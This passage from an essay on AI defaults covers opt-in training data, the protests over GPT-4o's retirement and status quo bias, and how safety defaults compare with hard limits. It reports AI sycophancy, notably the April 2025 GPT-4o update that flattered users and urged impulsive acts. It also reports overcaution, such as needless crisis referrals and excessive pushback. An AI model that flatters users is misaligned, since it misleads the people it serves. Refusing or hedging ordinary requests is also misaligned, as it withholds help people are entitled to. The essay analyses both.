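This argument is strongest when applied to people who approve of the training but would never opt in. One person's chats make no noticeable difference to the next model, and that person gets the improved model whether they share or not, so even a supporter has little reason to look for the setting. Low uptake under opt-in would then understate support, just as high uptake under opt-out overstates it. In the organ-donation experiment, almost twice as many people agreed when they had to choose as when they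 had to opt in. This is a reason to ask everyone a neutral question, but it doesn't justify assuming they would say yes.

Opt-in would probably also yield enough data for a large company. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users agreed, OpenAI would have the chats of 12 million people. Smaller developers would have a harder time. Anthropic nevertheless competed with the others under an opt-in rule until 2025, so ordinary users' chats can't have been indispensable, though it apparently changed the rule because it expected them to help. None of the companies says in its explanations how much they help.

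The worry about unusual volunteers is more serious. If a share *s* of users contribute their chats, and contributors differ from everyone else by *d* on some measure, the training data will be off by

(1 − *s*) × *d*.

Suppose health questions are 10 percentage points less common in contributors' chats than in other people's, and everyone chats equally often. If 10 percent of users opt in, the data will understate the share of health questions by 9 points. The error falls to 4 points if 60 percent agree when asked, and to half a point if 95 percent stay in under an opt-out. People who confide in a chatbot about their health may well be among the least willing to share those chats, so a model trained only on volunteers' chats could serve them worse.

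A company can correct part of this error by giving more weight to chats on topics that volunteers raise too rarely, but it needs to know roughly what everyone else talks about. Google already processes chats to create anonymized data whatever the user's settings, and that data might be enough to calculate the weights. Weighting can't supply conversations that no volunteer has, so some of the loss would remain. A company could also pay people for the kinds of conversation it lacks.

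If that loss is large and the risk to each user is small, a company might be justified in training on chats without anyone's agreement. That is roughly what it claims when it relies on legitimate interests. It would then need to show how much the chats improve its models and how well it protects the people in them, and the number of users who kept the default setting is not evidence of either. The same reasoning should apply to business customers, whose chats are presumably just as useful for training and whose absence also skews the data, but OpenAI accepts that loss and asks for their agreement first.

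## What protests over changed models show

People can be upset when a company changes a default they never chose. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Most of its users had never chosen it, but when OpenAI replaced it, some of them campaigned for months to get it back. This suggests that indifference isn't the only reason people keep defaults.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

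OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it was the default for 451 days, longer than any other model, excluding the original ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it several times during that period, and in April 2025 withdrew an update that had made it flatter people too much.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and other older models from most users' menus. Within hours people complained that GPT-5 was cold, robotic and less creative. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users, but free users could not return to any older model. According to an OpenAI post quoted in TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts*, by 15 August GPT-4o appeared in subscribers' menus under "Legacy models", but they had to turn on an extra setting to use other old models, such as o3.

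OpenAI also promised a warmer GPT-5 and added four preset personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It later said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the product could switch to another model mid-chat if the subject became sensitive or emotional.

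The protests resumed after OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a live interview with Sam Altman in which the podcast host said thousands of messages about the model were coming in. Some users tried to build their own copies through the API. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to Wu, four days later it also removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, which left operators with older fixed versions, the newest from November 2024.

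### What the 0.1 percent figure leaves out

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, though OpenAI had caused much of that shift by changing the default.

The 0.1 percent figure is a share of all users, most of whom couldn't select GPT-4o because they were on the free plan. If one user in twelve pays, as Faisal calculated for later in 2026, then 0.1 percent of all users is about 1.2 percent of subscribers. The figure also covers daily use, so if each GPT-4o user opened it only once a week, about 8 percent of subscribers would have used it in a week.

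Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. That may be low, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by late February, which would make it 900,000.

If the 1.2 percent estimate is roughly right, nearly 99 percent of subscribers used something else on a typical day. This is weak evidence that they preferred the newer model, because most people use whatever is preselected. The behaviour of the remaining 1 percent is more informative, because they were still using GPT-4o six months after OpenAI had replaced it as the default. Had they simply accepted the default, most of them would have been using GPT-5.2.

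### Preference, status quo bias or loss

The protesters may simply have liked how GPT-4o behaved. Some people want a warm, talkative assistant, and GPT-5 was less of one.

The protesters may instead have been attached to whatever model they already had, a tendency known as status quo bias. In that case, they would have defended GPT-5 just as fiercely if OpenAI had launched it first and then replaced it with GPT-4o.

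Or the protesters may have lost something that new users would not have had, such as a friendship or a set of working prompts they had built up with the model over months.

| Explanation | In a blind comparison, protesters would | People who started with GPT-5 would | If the new model became warmer, complaints would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for GPT-4o's behaviour | Pick GPT-4o | Often pick GPT-4o after trying both | Fall |
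| Status quo bias | Show no clear preference | Want to keep GPT-5 | Fade with time, whether or not it was warmer |
| Lost relationship or routine | Show little preference in a short test | Not miss GPT-4o | Continue until people had rebuilt what they lost |

### The classic experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, some students had inherited money and had to choose between four investments. Others got the same question, except that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four and moving it would cost almost nothing.

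If *n* is the share of students who pick an option when none of the options is the status quo, then the share who pick it is roughly

- 0.17 + 0.83*n* when it is the status quo
- 0.83*n* when another option is.

If half of people would pick an option when neither choice is presented as the status quo, about 59 percent pick it when it is the status quo and 41 percent when it is the alternative. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference.

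In another question, the students imagined running a firm that could move between an old building and a newer, more convenient one, with the landlord paying for the move. Those in the old building would pay extra rent to move, on average about 10 percent of the newer building's rent. Those already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22 percent to leave. People can evidently object strongly to losing something they didn't want enough to seek out.

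Because the decisions were imaginary and nobody was paid, Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health plans of Harvard University employees. Only about 3 percent of employees switched plans each year. New employees had no existing Harvard plan to stay with, so their choices suggested what people preferred without a status quo. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 23 percent of recent enrollees had the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 43 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980.

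Some of that gap may not be bias. Blue Cross let people choose their doctor, so leaving it could mean losing one they had seen for years. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same freedom became available in 1985, about 5 percent of all enrolled employees moved to it from the old plan within a year. The enrolment records don't show whether people stayed out of loyalty to a familiar plan or to a doctor, and GPT-4o's usage figures have the same problem.

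OpenAI could make the Harvard comparison with its own records. People who first used ChatGPT after August 2025 started with GPT-5, but those who subscribed could choose GPT-4o from the menu. If these new subscribers chose it nearly as often as earlier subscribers did, that would be good evidence of a real preference for its behaviour. OpenAI's announcement gave only one figure for all users combined.

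### Blind comparisons

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran the more careful of two blind tests soon after GPT-5 came out. It had 490 paid evaluators write prompts for 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice and venting. They compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, and called 9 percent a tie.

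GPT-4o's lead could be due to chance, although Surge AI describes it as a clear preference. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53 percent of some 770 comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 56 percent.

An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could vote between unlabelled replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who chose to post their results had preferred GPT-5. The site told both models to give short answers without formatting, which would have removed some of the style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

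So most people probably did not find GPT-4o much better. A minority may still have strongly preferred it, since people on both sides of a nearly even split can have strong feelings. One Surge AI evaluator said that talking to GPT-4o felt like talking to a friend, while another wanted practical dating advice and got reassurance instead.

When preferences are this evenly balanced, status quo bias could decide which model most people choose. If a tie counts as half a vote for each model, GPT-4o's share is 52.5 percent when neither model is the status quo. By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, 61 percent of people would then keep GPT-4o if they already had it, but only 44 percent would switch to it if they already had GPT-5.

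Blind tests also don't measure how people feel about a product they already know. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recall that Coca-Cola's customers preferred its new recipe by a large margin in blind tastings, but the old one outsold it three to one when both were on sale. Similarly, a test that shows people two unlabelled replies to a new prompt can't detect a friendship that a user has developed with a model over a year.

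In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score each of the 2,100 replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice best left to professionals.

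This is weaker evidence against the protesters than it looks. All three models had a system prompt with instructions to be warm, which may have removed the difference people were complaining about. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6 percent that did both. One user with a companion called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," so a warmer GPT-5 would not have satisfied that person.

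Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts in 38 languages and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, then declined but had not stopped by the end of March. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 11 percent personal support with tasks or a history of working together. A post could have two reasons. Wu's checks on the sorting are still preliminary, so small differences between these shares mean little.

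People's own explanations can't rule out status quo bias, because those who have it don't seem to notice it. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser told their students about the results, most accepted that the bias existed but doubted that it had affected them.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses a broader sample of opinion, 668,063 Reddit posts from communities about AI systems. After GPT-5's release, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, and the positive share fell by 3.5 points. People did not react this way to every new model. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share of posts about its models fell by 10.5 points, and on average OpenAI's releases slightly improved opinion.

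Most releases have not gone badly, but this doesn't rule out a simple dislike of change, because a release can add a model without taking others away. Many of the complaints about GPT-5 concerned the forced upgrade and the loss of GPT-4o. These complaints became less common after GPT-5.1, which could be because the new model was better or because people had got used to the change.

The general mood on Reddit therefore partly recovered within months, while #Keep4o was busiest half a year after the first removal. The most likely explanation is that many people mildly preferred GPT-4o or were used to it, and a much smaller group had lost something that a change of tone couldn't replace.

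Members of that group may also be unusually alert to change. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 22 percent of discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality drifting while the model version stayed the same. Some of this drift could be real, since companies update models without renaming them, and some could be imagined.

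### Why people who change nothing object to change

The number of users explains part of the puzzle. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Many others must have objected without using the hashtag, but a company that changes a default for hundreds of millions of people can face a large protest even if almost none of them mind.

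People who like a default have no reason to change it, so they behave the same way as people who have never thought about it. The people who loved GPT-4o's manner stood out only when OpenAI took the model away.

A sudden change also makes a default easier to see, because daily users can compare the new replies with the old ones. VentureBeat quotes a Reddit user who called GPT-4.5 "my only friend" and complained that the new model had answered with a single sentence. GPT-4.5 was never the default, so this user had presumably selected it.

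Some people objected to losing the choice itself. In Lai's sample, 28 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely than the others to express grief. Some overlap between choice and rights is unsurprising, since claims about rights are often claims about choice. But the finding is consistent with complaints such as "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and people can care about having an option even if they don't use it often.

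### Notice periods and legacy access

OpenAI has given more notice since August 2025, though the amount varies by model. It announced the retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 on 28 May 2026, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Anthropic had taken about two months to shut off three Claude 3 models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

| Models removed | Notice | Who could use them in the meantime |
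|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 models, 2025 | About two months | Existing users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Nobody on most plans, until OpenAI restored it for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Paying users |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days | Paying users, through the model settings |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days | Paying users, through the model settings |

Advance notice of a model's retirement doesn't prevent attachment to it. On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, whose retirement Anthropic had announced in May. They were saying farewell rather than campaigning, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's users differ too much for this to prove that the notice was the reason.

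The value of advance notice depends on what people are losing. Someone with a working routine can use 90 days to test their prompts on another model. For someone who prefers the old model's manner, notice only postpones the loss, unless the new model has a setting that comes close. Someone who regards the model as a friend gets time to say goodbye, and perhaps to save their chats and try to recreate the companion elsewhere. Some members of the Reddit companion community reportedly managed this, though one thought it would be almost impossible with GPT-5.

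Longer notice alone would not have satisfied most #Keep4o protesters. Wu found that in 42 percent of the posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to keep or restore access. In 12 percent, they wanted a fairer transition, a category that includes longer notice. In another 3.5 percent, they wanted long-term preservation, for example by releasing the model for people to run themselves.

Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise companies to keep established models available during transitions where possible. OpenAI argues against keeping them longer because retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. Running several models at once also costs more.

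Later retirements could help to separate the explanations for the GPT-4o protest. GPT-4.5 and o3 had never been ChatGPT's default, so their users had selected them. Retiring them should have drawn little protest if status quo bias towards a default was the main cause, but users should have objected if they had a real preference for these models or had built something up with them. No study seems to have counted protests over either retirement.

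When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically continued existing conversations on the nearest current model. This is convenient for people with no preference, but others may return to a long conversation and find a different model answering. Subscribers can use an older model for a while if it is still available. Free users, who are the great majority, generally get the new default immediately and can't switch back.

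## What defaults can and cannot do for safety

Most ChatGPT users stay with whatever model OpenAI ships, and this inertia can also protect them. When a company makes its default model better at detecting distress, hundreds of millions of people get the improvement without reading an announcement or changing a setting.

Protections that people have to set up reach fewer people than those that are on by default. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, has found that most families get little help from parental controls, especially on social media, because parents often find them confusing or never turn them on. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name one person for the company to alert if the adult's chats suggest a serious risk of self-harm. It helps only people who named someone before the crisis, and it couldn't work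 as a default because OpenAI can't guess whom a user trusts.

### Harms that nobody wants

Defaults are well suited to preventing harms that happen by accident or develop gradually. Someone who gets a poor reply in a crisis, or slowly stops thinking for themselves, didn't ask for that outcome and has no reason to switch off a protection against it.

Poor replies to users in crisis are the best-measured case. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million people a week, few of whom are likely to be adjusting their settings at the time. OpenAI retrained the default model in October 2025 and estimated that replies failing to meet its standards fell by 65 percent in conversations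 about self-harm and in those about psychosis or mania, and by about 80 percent in those where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote those standards and measured its own models against them. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But even a 39 percent reduction is large for a change that required no action from users.

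An outside test of a different change was less encouraging. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compared replies to the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI introduced teen protections in August 2026. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Among replies to those prompts, the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused either result. Still, a company can describe a default as safer even if some of its effects reduce safety.

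Overreliance is harder to measure. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised maths with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Once they lost access, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had never had one. The version with hints largely avoided this loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who chose how to use an AI. Those who took direct answers later solved fewer problems and skipped more than they had at the start, while those who asked for hints did not get worse. The two groups may also have differed in motivation, so the Turkish experiment is better evidence for changing the default.

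Making people more sceptical of an assistant does not necessarily make them better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode about 39 percent of its wrong advice, but also 28 percent of its correct advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested built-in prompts that encouraged people to question an AI's plan, and found a significant difference in overreliance between only two of the designs.

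Flattery may be the harm that most needs a good default, because people like being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the comparison approximates the effect of a less flattering default. After one conversation, users of the flattering model were 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions right after the chat, so it is unclear how many people went on to apologize.

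Developers have reduced flattery in their own tests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports flattery in 9 percent of guidance conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. One of its examples is telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The company trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training.

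### When a few people cause most of the harm

A default does little to stop someone looking for harmful help, because that person has a reason to change it. The number of people who keep a default is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, as is also the case with bank overdrafts.

Suppose a default prevents 90 percent of a harm among people who keep it and none among those who leave it. If *h* is the share of the harm that comes from those who leave, the default removes

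0.9 × (1 − *h*)

of the total. With 5 percent of users leaving, the result can be anything from excellent to nearly useless:

| Share of the harm that comes from the 5% who leave | Share of all harm removed |
|---|---|
| 5% (spread evenly) | 85.5% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 9% |

Poor replies to people in crisis probably belong near the top of the table, and deliberate misuse near the bottom. Emotional reliance is harder to place. Most people become reliant without intending to, but those most attached to a warm assistant may be the most likely to seek out a warmer one, as some of GPT-4o's users did.

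A safety protection that is only a default can be lost when people change the setting. OpenAI partly deals with this problem by moving sensitive conversations to a safer model, even if the user has changed the default.

Protections can also be missing before a user starts a conversation. Operators can switch some of them off, and their products presumably lack others, such as the helpline banner that Anthropic shows on Claude.ai when a small monitoring model detects talk of suicide. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, other people can retrain it, which can remove both its defaults and its hard limits.

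### The flattering update of April 2025

A mistake in a default reaches everyone as easily as a protection does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This made it an unusually bad source of advice on decisions such as whether to quit a job. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

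OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

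OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about its tone. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, whom defaults affect least, so they offered little protection against a fault that would affect everyone else. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' doubts and released the update.

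- On Thursday 24 April it began sending the update to users, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly.
- On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

So most users had the update for three or four days. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so people who noticed something odd had no official explanation.

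A larger trial might not have helped. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 people has only a 39 percent chance of including anyone it would harm, while a release to 500 million would harm 50,000. And because people like flattery, a trial of any size that measures what they like could have approved the flattering update.

OpenAI said it would start testing for flattery before launches, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised a choice of several default personalities, saying "a single default can't capture every preference". Offering a choice was a reasonable response to differences in taste but a poor remedy for flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered could choose the most flattering personality.

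More variety among companies' assistants would limit the damage from one mistake. If ten equally popular assistants each had an independent 10 percent chance of shipping a bad update in a given year, the expected number of people affected would be the same as with a single assistant. But the chance of all users getting a bad update would fall from one in ten to one in ten billion. In practice the risks aren't independent, because companies train on similar feedback. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models from several developers endorsed users' actions on average 49 percent more often than people did.

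Central control makes mistakes quicker to correct. OpenAI could replace the faulty model in a day because it ran every copy. A developer that had released the same model for download could publish a better version but couldn't make anyone install it.

### Choosing between a default and a hard limit

If defaults fail where harm is concentrated, a company could turn the protection into a hard limit. That would also restrict people who had a good reason to change the default, such as a novelist who wants a cruel character or a nurse who doesn't need a warning.

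Let *H* be the total harm without any protection and *h* the share of it that comes from people who would leave the default. A hard limit stops a share *k* of that remaining harm, since some people will get around it or use another product. If *B* is the benefit that people with good reasons would lose, a hard limit is better than a default when

*khH* > *B*.

If total harm *H* is 100 and spread evenly across users, the 5% who leave the default cause 5 units of it. A hard limit that prevents a share *k* = 0.9 of their harm prevents 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, so it is worth having only if it burdens legitimate users by less than that. If those 5% cause nine tenths of the harm, the limit prevents 81 units, which can justify it even if it annoys many people. If half of these determined users get around the limit, it prevents only 45.

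Help with a biological weapon easily passes this test, because *H* is enormous and almost nobody outside a small profession has a good reason to ask for it. Flattery fails because people sometimes want only encouragement, for example on the morning of an exam, and a rule that no user could relax would deny it to everyone to protect a minority.

The formula leaves out who suffers the harm. Harm to other people should count in full, but many would give less weight to harm to an adult who understands the risk and has chosen to take it, which favours a default. That argument is weaker for emotional reliance, because the person may not notice it developing.

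The choice between a default and a hard limit also depends on how sure the company is that its rule is right. Users who notice a bad default can change it, but only the company can correct a bad hard limit. During the April update, people could at least write custom instructions asking ChatGPT not to flatter them. A company that is unsure about a rule should therefore generally start with a default, unless the harm would be irreversible.

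The same protection can be a default for one person and a limit for another. ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting makes the model more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence. It is on by default for teenagers, and they can't turn it off themselves. Parents can also use Study Hours to make a teenager's new chats start in a tutoring mode, but this protection is much weaker. Common Sense Media found that one small edit took a chat out of the mode, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Study Hours helps students who want to learn, but parents can't rely on it to keep a teenager in tutoring mode.

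### Defaults that are too strict

A stricter default can protect people less than a milder one if it leads more of them to switch it off. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, lowering the default office temperature by 1 degree reduced the temperatures people chose more than lowering it by 2 degrees did. The default also had less effect on people who had often adjusted their thermostats beforehand. Research Live's *Defaults are not always the silver bullet* describes a trial in which employees' pension contributions were set at 12 percent of pay, and 60 percent of them switched to a lower rate.

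People sometimes keep a default even when it costs them money. *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) examined carbon offsets for more than 30,000 flights. The default had a large effect even when several hundred euros were at stake, though the effect shrank as the cost rose.

When an assistant pushes back too much, the harm is mostly irritation. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and it recovered from flattering conversations 37 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the larger Opus 4.5. But testers sometimes found Haiku's objections excessive, and Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus.

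Suppose a harm is spread evenly across users, and a mild default prevents 60 percent of it among those who keep the default. If 5 percent of users leave it, the default prevents 57 percent of the total harm (0.95 × 0.6). A strict default that prevents 90 percent among those who keep it prevents more in total only if fewer than about 37 percent of users leave. If 40 percent leave, it prevents 54 percent of the total and also annoys many users.

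One way to be strict without driving users away is to intervene only when there are signs of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs in rare, high-risk cases. In difficult tests on suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations, the notes and new training together improved the rate of safe replies by 39 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

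Detectors of rare dangers produce many false alarms. If 0.15 percent of users are at risk, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else, only about one in eight of the people it flags is at risk. Mentioning a helpline does the other seven very little harm, but ending the conversation or alerting a relative could harm them considerably. Even mild referrals can become less effective when repeated. Common Sense Media's testers got a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, though its experts judged that none of the questions needed one. A teenager who sees such referrals often enough may stop reading them.

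People who find an assistant too cautious can also move to a less careful one, which puts them beyond the first assistant's hard limits as well as its defaults. A company can count the users who switch off a protection but can't see what happens to those who leave, so its figures will tend to make a strict default look safer than it is.
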